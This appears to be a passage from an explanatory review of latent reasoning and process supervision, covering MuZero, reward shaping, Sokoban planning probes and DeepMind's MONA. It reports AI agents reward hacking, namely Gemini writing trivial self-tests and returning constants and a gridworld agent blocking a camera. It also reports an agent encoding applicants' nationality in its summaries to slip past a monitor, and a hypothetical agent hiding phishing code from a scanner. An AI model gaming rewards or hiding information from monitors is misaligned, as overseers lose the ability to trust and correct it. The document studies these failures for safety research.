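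Depth here means how many layers of computation a model can use before it has to write a token. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* describes a four-layer model that runs its middle two layers three times, making it as deep as an ordinary eight-layer model. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning, as Huginn and Ouro do on long problems, so Astra's change is smaller than Coconut's. Infobae's *Por qué Astra, la nueva IA de OpenAi, preocupa a expertos* (2026) also reports that Astra makes limited use of the technique and that its chain of thought should stay readable.

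Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is more worried about what OpenAI might do next. In remarks quoted by Infobae, he said he did not know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, but that OpenAI could now choose to increase the recurrence massively. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı* relays a report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also discussed the technique.

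Training is one obstacle to using far more loops. Astral Codex Ten argues that a model can't yet keep looping until it has solved a whole problem, partly because it learned to reason from human text and has no comparable examples of reasoning in vectors. RLTT, SLPO and LTC are early attempts to train models without such examples, by rewarding right answers. If methods like these work on large models, developers will have less reason to make the models write their reasoning down, and supervisors will have fewer written steps to grade.

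## Learned planners: MuZero and Sokoban networks

Researchers were training hidden steps on their consequences before language models used latent reasoning. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a DeepMind system that plans its moves in vectors and has training targets for every step its learned model predicts. Ought still put MuZero at the outcome-based end of its spectrum. That seems fair, because the targets record what followed from each move, not whether anyone approved of it.

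### How MuZero plans

MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, looked ahead with a perfect simulator that contained the rules of the game. MuZero has to learn a replacement for the simulator, and it does so with three functions. The representation function $h$ turns recent observations, such as Go positions or Atari screens, into a hidden state. The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function $f$ returns a policy $p$, which is a probability for each possible next action, and a value $v$, which is the total reward to expect from there:

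$$s^0=h(o_1,\dots,o_t),\qquad r^k,\,s^k=g(s^{k-1},a^k),\qquad p^k,\,v^k=f(s^k)$$

Before each move, MuZero builds a tree of possible futures with an algorithm called Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation starts at $s^0$ and follows imagined actions until it reaches one that the search has not tried. Along the way it picks the action with the highest value of

$$Q(a)+c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1+N(a)}$$

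where $Q(a)$ is the average value found so far after action $a$, $P(a)$ is the policy's probability for it, $N(a)$ is how often the search has tried it, and $c$ is about 1.25. Suppose the search has tried one move eight times, with an average value of 0.6 and a policy probability of 0.2. It has tried another move once, with a value of 0.5 and a probability of 0.7. The first move scores 0.68 and the second 1.81, so the search looks at the second move again.

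At the end of the path, $g$ and $f$ each run once to add a new state to the tree, and the new value updates the averages along the path. MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, then chose its move according to how often the search had tried each move. It played Go slightly better than AlphaZero and beat the best earlier Atari system in 42 of 57 games.

### A target at every imagined step

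To train MuZero, Schrittwieser and colleagues take a stretch of a recorded game, give the representation function the observations up to its first position, and feed the moves that followed into the dynamics function. Leaving out a penalty on large weights, the loss is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell^{\,r}(u_{t+k},r_t^k)+\ell^{\,v}(z_{t+k},v_t^k)+\ell^{\,p}(\pi_{t+k},p_t^k)\Big]$$

Each $\ell$ measures the error of one prediction. The reward target $u$ is the reward the game gave. The policy target $\pi$ is the distribution over moves that the tree search produced at that point. In board games the value target $z$ is the final result, and in Atari it combines the next few rewards with the search's estimate of the rewards after them. With $K=5$, one position provides six value targets, six policy targets and five reward targets.

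This is dense, step-level training without any text. DeepSeek had difficulty deciding what counts as a step, but here each step is one action in the game. After every recorded action, the predictions can be compared with a real reward and a real next position, whereas Coconut's vectors have no such events to match.

However, the targets don't come from anyone checking whether each move is sound. If Black wins a recorded game of Go, the value target at every step is a Black win, even right after a Black blunder. Over many games the value network can learn that Black usually loses from such positions, but a single game gives every step the same credit, much as outcome-only GRPO does with the steps of a solution. The policy target is more specific to each step, because the search may have ranked a different move above the one played. But the search evaluates moves using MuZero's own predictions,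 which come from earlier results.

The hidden state itself has no training target. Schrittwieser and colleagues don't require it to match the true state of the game or to hold enough information to reconstruct the board. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such a model value-equivalent, meaning that it preserves the quantities needed to choose actions but not every detail of the world. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) interprets MuZero's loss in the same way. A value-equivalent model of an Atari game could ignore decorations on the screen that never affected the score.

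### What MuZero's model learns

*Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) found that the states MuZero predicts with its dynamics function usually drift out of the region where its representation function places real observations. This drift matters because, as He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) found in *What model does MuZero learn?*, the predicted values don't stay accurate.

He et al. trained 80 MuZero agents on two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and on the Atari game Breakout. The agents' learned models predicted rewards very accurately over short horizons, but the errors grew as the horizon lengthened, even within the horizon used in training. The errors were also larger for action sequences that the agent was unlikely to take.

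They then ran the search without guidance from the learned policy and replaced the value network's estimates with random play inside the model, so any success would have to come from the dynamics function. The search worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much worse than with the true rules, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. This weakness normally goes unnoticed because the policy keeps the search near familiar actions, where the model is more accurate.

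A supervisor who used MuZero's model to compare plans would therefore get the least reliable predictions about the plans MuZero had rejected. Suppose MuZero chose a risky landing in Lunar Lander, and the supervisor used the model to predict how a slower descent would have gone. If MuZero rarely descends slowly, the prediction could easily be wrong.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) tried to make MuZero's hidden states readable. They trained MuZero on five games with an added decoder that reconstructed the observation from the hidden state. In 9×9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row), the decoded boards were accurate at first but blurred as the model predicted further ahead. In the Atari games, small moving objects such as the ball in Breakout were often blurred or missing.

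The decoder had little overall effect on playing strength. Play improved slightly in Go and Gomoku, by 89 and 49 Elo rating points, and also improved in Ms. Pacman, but got slightly worse in Breakout and Pong. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) had also found that a reconstruction loss made the model more faithful without fundamentally changing how MuZero used planning. So making a planner's states easier to read may not weaken its play much, at least in games. These results are weaker evidence about an ordinary MuZero, because the decoder's loss also shaped the states it was reading.

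SIM-CoT's decoder has the same role for language models, but it is trained to match one particular written solution, whereas MuZero's is trained to match the real next position and so doesn't penalise an unusual but sound plan. A grader could use the decoded boards to check basic facts about a plan. In one Gomoku search tree, Guei and colleagues found mistakes that even a weak player could spot: imagined moves onto occupied points and moves after the game had ended. The decoded boards for those states were blurry.

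MuZero plays well despite these mistakes because the search averages many values, and some of the errors cancel. The averaging has limits, since performance in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. It also complicates step-by-step grading, because a grader could penalise an illegal position deep in the tree that hardly affected MuZero's choice of a correct move.

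### Rewards along the way

Programmers were giving learning systems intermediate rewards, a practice called reward shaping, long before anyone graded written reasoning. These rewards can teach unintended behavior. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle and received rewards for progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly.

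Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some of these failures to the form of the reward and found a form that avoids them. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might estimate how close the state is to the goal. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* write the extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ as

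$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number that makes later rewards count for less. Adding $F$ to the original reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, whatever potentials the designer chooses.

Suppose an agent can be in three states, Far, Near and Goal. It can move from Far to Near, from Near back to Far, or from Near to Goal, which ends the task and gives a reward of 1. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. The designer might add a flat bonus of 0.5 for every move from Far to Near, or might instead give Near a potential of 0.5 and the other two states a potential of 0. With the potentials, the agent would receive 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for moving from Far to Near, −0.5 for moving back, and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for moving to Goal. The table gives the total discounted reward for three routes that start at Near.

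| Route from Near | No extra reward | Flat bonus | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to Goal | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Back to Far once, then to Goal | 0.81 | 1.26 | 0.31 |
| Back and forth forever | 0 | 2.37 | −0.5 |

With the flat bonus, the best route is to go back and forth forever, like the cyclist. The potential-based reward lowers every total by exactly 0.5, so the order stays the same. This happens because the extra rewards along any route cancel except for the starting potential:

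$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=-\Phi(s_0)$$

The agent still benefits, because it now receives 0.45 for its first useful move and can start learning before it reaches Goal. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for certain learning algorithms, the shaping has the same effect as using the potentials as initial value estimates, so they act as a first guess that experience can correct.

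Some rewards for language models fit this pattern. With Yuan and colleagues' token rewards, a model gains nothing from a detour that raises the running total and then lowers it again. The summed PRM scores in *Stop Summation* did not protect against padding in this way.

Shaping is useful for credit assignment, but it can't serve the other purpose of process supervision, which is to let a supervisor's approval override results. If the agent can reach Goal sooner by a shortcut that its supervisor disapproves of, no potential-based reward can make it prefer the longer route in the end, because the best policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues' condition is also necessary. According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, any other addition to the reward can change which policy is best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. A supervisor who wants approval to override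 results therefore has to give up the guarantee and risk a badly chosen reward creating a new loop.

### Planning without a search

MuZero's designers wrote its search algorithm by hand, but some networks have learned to plan without being given one. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained networks on several puzzles, including Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes around a grid onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible to solve.

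The network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), keeps a list of numbers for every square of the grid and updates them repeatedly before each move. The standard version has three layers and runs them three times per move. It has no built-in rules, simulator or search tree. Training adjusted the whole network to earn more reward. The reward was 10 for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target and −1 for pushing one off, with a penalty of 0.01 per time step. Apart from discounting, the rewards of 1 and −1 match changes in the number of boxes on targets, so they work much like potential-based reward shaping, and the network can't gain reward by repeatedly pushing the same box on and off a target.

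The DRC solved 99% of the standard test levels. It also solved about 5% more of a harder set when Guez and colleagues made it stand still for a few steps at the start. Since nothing on the board changed during those steps, the network must have been using the extra computation. This looks like planning, but it doesn't show whether the network has a plan or what the plan is.

### Reading the plan

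Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan inside a DRC they had trained on an 8×8 version of Sokoban. They guessed that the network would represent, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. The possible values for each are up, down, left, right and never.

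To test the guess, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal numbers. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for one square, and predicted what would happen there later in the level. It had 160 adjustable parameters, too few to compute a Sokoban solution itself. The probes did far better than similar ones given the board instead of the network's numbers. This is good evidence that the network had computed the future moves and stored them square by square.

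When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the grid, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In some levels the network began with a direct route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The predictions became more accurate when the network had five extra steps of computation.

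A probe can read information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally takes the short route. To change the plan for a square, they added the probe's vector for the desired direction, $w_k$, to the numbers $g_{x,y}$ stored there:

$$g'_{x,y}\leftarrow g_{x,y}+w_k$$

The researchers added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for a direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded only if the network then solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels to test the player's route and 200 to test a box's route, and for comparison they repeated the test with vectors from untrained probes.

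| Layer altered | Player's route, trained probe | Player's route, untrained probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The untrained vectors sometimes worked too, and their results varied widely, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the short route in any way. The trained vectors still worked much more often in every comparison. This is stronger causal evidence than tests of most latent reasoning models provide. Replacing Coconut's thoughts with noise lowers its accuracy, whereas Bush and colleagues wrote a specific new plan into the network, which then carried it out.

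Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a more direct way to read plans in another DRC. Each layer of the network holds 32 numbers for every square of the grid, and a channel is one of those numbers across all the squares. Many single channels, called path channels, represented one direction of movement, so a high number on a square meant that a box there would move that way. When the researchers erased what 59 of these path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, while erasing 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%.

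The channels were also better than probes for changing the network's next move. Altering the channels for box movement succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for a probe. For the player's own movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%, both low because the player's channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that probes do worse because they also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

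Some of the Sokoban network's weights extend a planned route one square at a time, and others suppress a route that runs into a wall. Multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4 helped a network trained on 10×10 boards solve a 40×40 level.

One of their findings suggests that inferring a system's aims from its plans is risky. In training, each step reduced this network's reward by 0.1, so a short route earned more than a long one. The path channels don't represent that penalty. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route connects a box to a target first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. A grader who could read the path channels perfectly would see where the network was going, but could easily misjudge why it chose that route.

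### Rewarding a plan

A trainer might want to reward a plan like this before the network acts on it, because the plan is readable, divides into squares and directions, and affects behaviour, as the interventions show. Bush and colleagues and Taufeeque and colleagues used their readings to explain and steer trained networks, but neither group used them as a reward in training.

The trainer would need a separate standard for what makes a plan good. Bush and colleagues labelled each square by what the network did later, so an accurate probe shows what the network plans to do, whether or not the plan is good. In Sokoban, a program could follow the arrows and check that every box reaches a target. It could also enforce a rule unrelated to winning, such as keeping boxes out of a certain corridor. Either check would give a judged label to a plan that contains no words. In most other settings no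 program can do this, so a person would have to understand the decoded plan well enough to judge it.

The trainer would also have to choose when to read the plan. A DRC often starts with a bad route and then corrects it. Penalising the early route could discourage the network from exploring alternatives. Penalising the abandoned lines in R1-Zero's reasoning carries the same risk. Grading the plan just before the network moves seems safer, although on long levels the plan may change again afterwards.

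The hardest requirement is that the probe stay accurate once the reward depends on its output. Training could raise the reward by improving the plan, or by changing the activations so that the probe decodes a good plan while the network follows another. The second would probably be easy with a 160-parameter probe, especially if some of its weight is on channels that don't affect behaviour. Using only channels that interventions have shown to affect behaviour should help, but training could move the plan to different channels. The trainer would have to repeat the interventions during training, and could keep a second probe out of the reward to check whether the two probes' outputs begin to differ.

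Another check would be to compare the decoded plan with the moves that follow. If the decoded plan has a box going left but the network pushes it right, something has gone wrong with the plan or with the probe's reading of it. Latent thoughts in a maths problem don't allow this comparison, because no visible action follows each one. However, the check only works after each move has been made, so a plan to do something irreversible might pass every comparison until the last move.

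Guei and colleagues tried a milder version of the same idea by training MuZero on what its hidden states depict. Their loss pushed those states to match the real board, which taught the model to represent positions accurately but not to prefer plans that a supervisor would endorse. They also had the correct answer for every state, whereas nobody has a correct answer for how good a plan is.

### Planning towards a picture

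Sokoban's grid makes plans unusually easy to read, since each part of the network corresponds to a square. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, plans in a representation of ordinary video that has no such layout. Its encoder learned by predicting the representations of hidden parts of videos. A version for robot arms then learned to predict how an action would change the representation of the scene. Given a picture of the goal, it searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted result is close to the picture's representation. The robot carries out the first action and plans again.

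A grader could measure how far each predicted state is from the goal, or compare the prediction with what the camera records after the action. Both measurements can help find errors in the model, but a small distance between vectors doesn't mean that a person would approve of how the arm got there. A person can judge the goal picture more easily. For longer tasks, such as picking up an object and putting it somewhere else, Meta's researchers also supplied pictures of intermediate goals. Someone could approve or reject each picture without decoding the vectors between them, although the robot would still choose its own movements from one picture to the next.

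## MONA: approving actions instead of thoughts

A person can approve the pictures that guide a robot without decoding the vectors it plans with. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, applies a similar idea to training. An overseer judges each action an agent takes without having to read the reasoning behind it. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.

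MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps to work. An overseer who checks each step separately may see nothing wrong with any of them.

### Cutting off later rewards

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in state $s_i$ learns to choose the action $a$ that maximises its immediate reward plus the rewards it can expect later:

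$$r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

MONA removes the sum and puts the overseer's approval in its place:

$$r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing what the action leads to. An agent can still learn a plan with many steps if the overseer sees why each step helps, but it gains nothing by preparing a trick that earns reward later.

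Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money through a computer and discovers phishing. If a scanner penalises malicious code, ordinary training might teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code earns no extra reward unless the overseer thinks it looks useful, even if the overseer has never considered this trick. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action.

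Scoring each step does not by itself provide this protection. In DeepSeekMath's process-supervised version of GRPO, for example, an early step can still earn credit by making high scores easier to get later. Farquhar and colleagues therefore gave the ordinary agent and the MONA agent the same step rewards in their two experiments with language models, and changed only whether later rewards counted toward earlier steps.

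### Writing tests and then passing them

In the coding experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A frozen copy of the model scored each test on whether its input was valid and its expected output was correct, but not on whether the tests covered the whole problem. The reward for the code was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 per character. The score for the tests counted a tenth as much as the reward for the code.

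The researchers trained on 649 problems, evaluated on 500 others and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. Gemini could already solve problems like these, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was clearly hacking the reward. When the problem was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The code passed every test and was eight characters shorter than a real solution. Later in training, the agent's code returned a constant. The MONA agent used Python's sorting function. It earned less measured reward than the ordinary agent, but did better on thorough tests that neither agent had seen.

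MONA's overseer didn't reward thorough tests either, so the MONA agent's broader tests probably came from habits the model already had. Ordinary training gradually removed those habits because easy tests led to a higher reward for the code. MONA preserved them, which helps only if the original habits are reasonably good.

### A gridworld without words

The prompts in the coding experiment told the model not to give reasoning, so there was no chain of thought to grade. In a second experiment, Camera Dropbox, the agent doesn't use language. It moves around a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole, and it gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the designers intend the agent to push in only one. But the agent can use a box to block the camera and then push both boxes into the hole.

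Suppose pushing in one box takes six moves, and blocking the camera and pushing in both takes fifteen. The intended route earns 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 and the hack earns 2 − 0.15 = 1.85, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours the hack.

For MONA, the researchers calculated a move's approval as the reward that an ideal policy, one that pushes in exactly one box, could still earn afterwards. A move in the intended direction might leave five moves to go and have an approval of 0.95, while a move towards blocking the camera might leave seven and have an approval of 0.93. The agent chooses the first move because its approval is higher, and the 1.85 is not part of the comparison.

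*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results for neural-network agents from the original researchers' published data. The ordinary agent hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and did the intended task 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent hacked the reward 0.0% of the time and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. Training with MONA also corrected an agent that initially always blocked the camera, so the method does more than keep an agent from discovering the trick.

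Hacking returned when Farquhar and colleagues let the agent optimise over more future steps. When blocking the camera took more boxes, hacking returned only if the agent optimised over still more steps.

These results show that step-by-step feedback can prevent a hack without written reasoning, and without anyone decoding a plan as researchers did with the Sokoban networks. But the approval came from a policy that already did the task correctly, and few real overseers have one. Adding random noise to the approval made the agent less reliable, though even with a lot of noise, at least one planning horizon gave good performance without hacking.

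### Approval that doesn't depend on results

MONA's approval works like a judged label, and the researchers explicitly rule out rollout labels like Math-Shepherd's. Their third experiment shows why.

Gemini rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after seeing only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in that version. In the made-up data, the correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while income and expenses pointed to it only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

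The ordinary agent almost never triggered the monitor but scored well above 0.4. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the agent's reward fell sharply, which confirmed that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the same change had little effect on its reward.

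The researchers then had a frozen model make the loan decision from the MONA agent's rewritten application, and used the reward for that decision as the agent's approval. The agent went back to hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries. This is direct evidence that rollout labels can reward a step for passing a hidden message to whatever model continues from it.

An overseer who relies on someone else's predictions can run into the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues describe a prediction market whose traders notice the hidden nationality and correctly bet on a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed. The researchers usually expect better results when the overseer predicts how useful an action will be and approves it only if the reason makes sense.

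### What the overseer has to understand

Instead of readable thoughts, MONA needs actions small enough to evaluate and an overseer who can foresee roughly what they will lead to.

Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step the largest unit that people can evaluate accurately. Natural choices include a single turn of dialogue or a single web request. In the coding experiment, a step was a whole program, and an agent could cheat within it by recognising each test's input and returning the expected output. MONA does not prevent this kind of cheating. Similarly, an agent that submits 2,000 lines of code as one action can include a back door within that step. Smaller steps are easier to check, but there are more of them, and the overseer sees less of the project in each.

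The need for foresight also limits what an agent can learn. In a 2016 match, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. MONA would probably not have taught it that move, because an overseer wouldn't have seen the point in advance. A MONA agent can still outperform its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval measures the rewards an expert would go on to earn, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. But an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning will usually earn more of the measured reward. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, when developers could still detect and fix reward hacking.

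Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, expects much greater drawbacks for advanced AI. He was writing about an earlier version of the idea, which Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, had explained to him. In one example, an AI designing an aeroplane proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This might be exactly the right question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the design can't distinguish it from a thousand similar but useless questions. Since the AI learns only to propose steps that look good to the auditor, its training doesn't favour the useful question. The auditor might have to redo much of the project to judge one step.

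In another example, the AI says it is unsure about a laser safety rule and asks to buy the standard for $225. The auditor can't check whether this is true, so training rewards purchases that sound informative whether or not the AI needs the information.

Neither example shows that the drawback would be prohibitive. An auditor could follow a project from the start, and an AI could explain its proposals, although Farquhar and colleagues warn that explanations can make it easier for the AI to mislead the overseer within a single step. Byrnes's concern is still serious for long projects, and the published experiments barely test it, because the language-model tasks had two steps each and the gridworld's overseer had access to the value of every move.

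Heath replaced the gridworld overseer's exact approval with a less perfect version based on simple classifiers. One predicted whether a move belonged to the intended behaviour, another predicted whether it belonged to a hack, and the difference between the two predictions became the approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked the reward but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. Heath points out that an agent that usually fails has little opportunity to hack, so the hacking rate of zero isn't strong evidence of safety. The classifiers also needed examples of hacking to learn from, whereas MONA is supposed to work even when the overseer can't recognise a hack. It is still unknown whether an overseer that has to learn what to approve can train a capable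 agent.

### What goes on inside a step

Suppose an AI thinks for five hours and then proposes to send one email. In the version of process-based supervision that Byrnes analyses, nobody needs to be able to read the thinking. But the AI must have no way to affect the outside world during those five hours, and the audit of the email must train only the thinking that led to it. Ought's version, by contrast, relied on breaking the reasoning into parts that people could understand.

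Byrnes agrees that this solves a real problem, as training would no longer reinforce small acts of manipulation or power-seeking just because they happened to work. But he calls the name "almost a shell game", since the email is itself the outcome of a hidden process. He has a point, because although this kind of training is process-based from one action to the next, each action is still trained on an outcome, the auditor's verdict.

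Within those five hours, training reinforces whatever thinking produces a proposal the auditor likes. Byrnes expects this to include planning ahead, inventing new strategies and predicting how the auditor will react. He also thinks the AI would probably come to care about events beyond the next audit, because predicting the future helps it predict what the auditor will say. As long as those longer-term aims lead to proposals the auditor likes, training won't remove them. In an unfamiliar situation, the AI might then propose something that looks acceptable but is the first step in a plan of its own.

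Farquhar and colleagues also say that MONA removes an incentive for multi-step hacking but doesn't guarantee that an agent won't do it. For example, an agent might pursue hacks because of a character its developers gave it in other training, since MONA's objective does not address aims the agent already has.

Byrnes thinks the danger depends on how much hidden thinking takes place between audits. An hour of thinking with a large scratchpad worries him more than a single pass through GPT-4. Allowing only a little thinking would ease his concern, but he doubts that an AI limited this way could do much useful work. He also assumes that future AI will learn a model of the world and plan with it through reinforcement learning, and he says his conclusions may not apply to language models.

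### The dispute over hidden reasoning

Hidden reasoning may hardly matter if an overseer approves every action, because a thought can do harm only through an action, and under MONA later rewards don't reinforce earlier actions. The Camera Dropbox experiment supports this view, since the agent had no readable thoughts and still learned not to block the camera. But each action was a single move whose value the overseer could calculate exactly, and a small network trained on one game is unlikely to have aims outside it. The experiment shows that MONA can change what training rewards, but it doesn't show whether MONA can control a capable model with a plan of its own.

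Some advocates of latent reasoning argue that it could make models safer. Their argument concerns tasks such as writing jokes, where no program can check the answer. Training written reasoning on these tasks usually requires a grader, which the model can learn to trick. When the reasoning consists of vectors, developers can instead train the model to predict good answers written by people, passing the error back through all of its reasoning, as in Coconut. Nobody scores the model's own output, so there is no grader to trick.

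That is an advantage over training against a learned grader, but it doesn't require vectors. Developers can also reward a written chain of thought based on how probable it makes a known good answer, although this may take more samples or computation. The method also struggles when many different answers would be good. For example, reasoning that leads to an excellent joke gets a poor score if the collected answer is a different joke. For agents that use tools, developers would probably still need reinforcement learning, and therefore a grader wherever success is hard to check.

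The more basic objection is that training a model to predict good answers does not specify how it should reason. A model with harmless aims and a model with harmful ones could give the same answers throughout training and behave differently afterwards. Critics of the argument say that written reasoning lets training influence some of the process that produces the answer. Most of the computation happens outside the text, but on a long problem the model has to do much of its work through the words it writes. Training it to reason well in words can therefore change how it reaches an answer as well as the answer itself.

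This depends on the model using the text it writes, as Huginn does on GSM8K. When a model can solve a problem without writing out steps, training the text may have little effect on the reasoning.

The loan experiment also shows that forcing reasoning through text doesn't ensure that a monitor will understand it. The rewritten application was the only link between the agent's two steps, so all the information for the decision had to pass through readable text. The ordinary agent still got the nationality past the monitor. It did the same in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, so the behavior didn't require pressure from the monitor. The researchers suspect that Gemini's earlier training had already made it reluctant to mention nationality openly.

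Written reasoning still has an advantage over vectors because people can read it without first building a decoder. For example, anyone who compares the summaries for a Welsh and an English applicant with identical finances can see the difference in tone. On balance, hidden reasoning seems worse for alignment when an agent thinks for a long time before acting, and seems to matter much less when each action is small and follows little computation.

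Developers could also combine MONA with written reasoning by having the overseer approve only the actions while a separate monitor reads the chain of thought. Training would then put no direct pressure on the reasoning to look good, though approval would still reinforce any reasoning that helped mislead the overseer. The monitor might catch a plan that no single action reveals. For an agent that reasons in vectors, the monitor would also need a reliable decoder.
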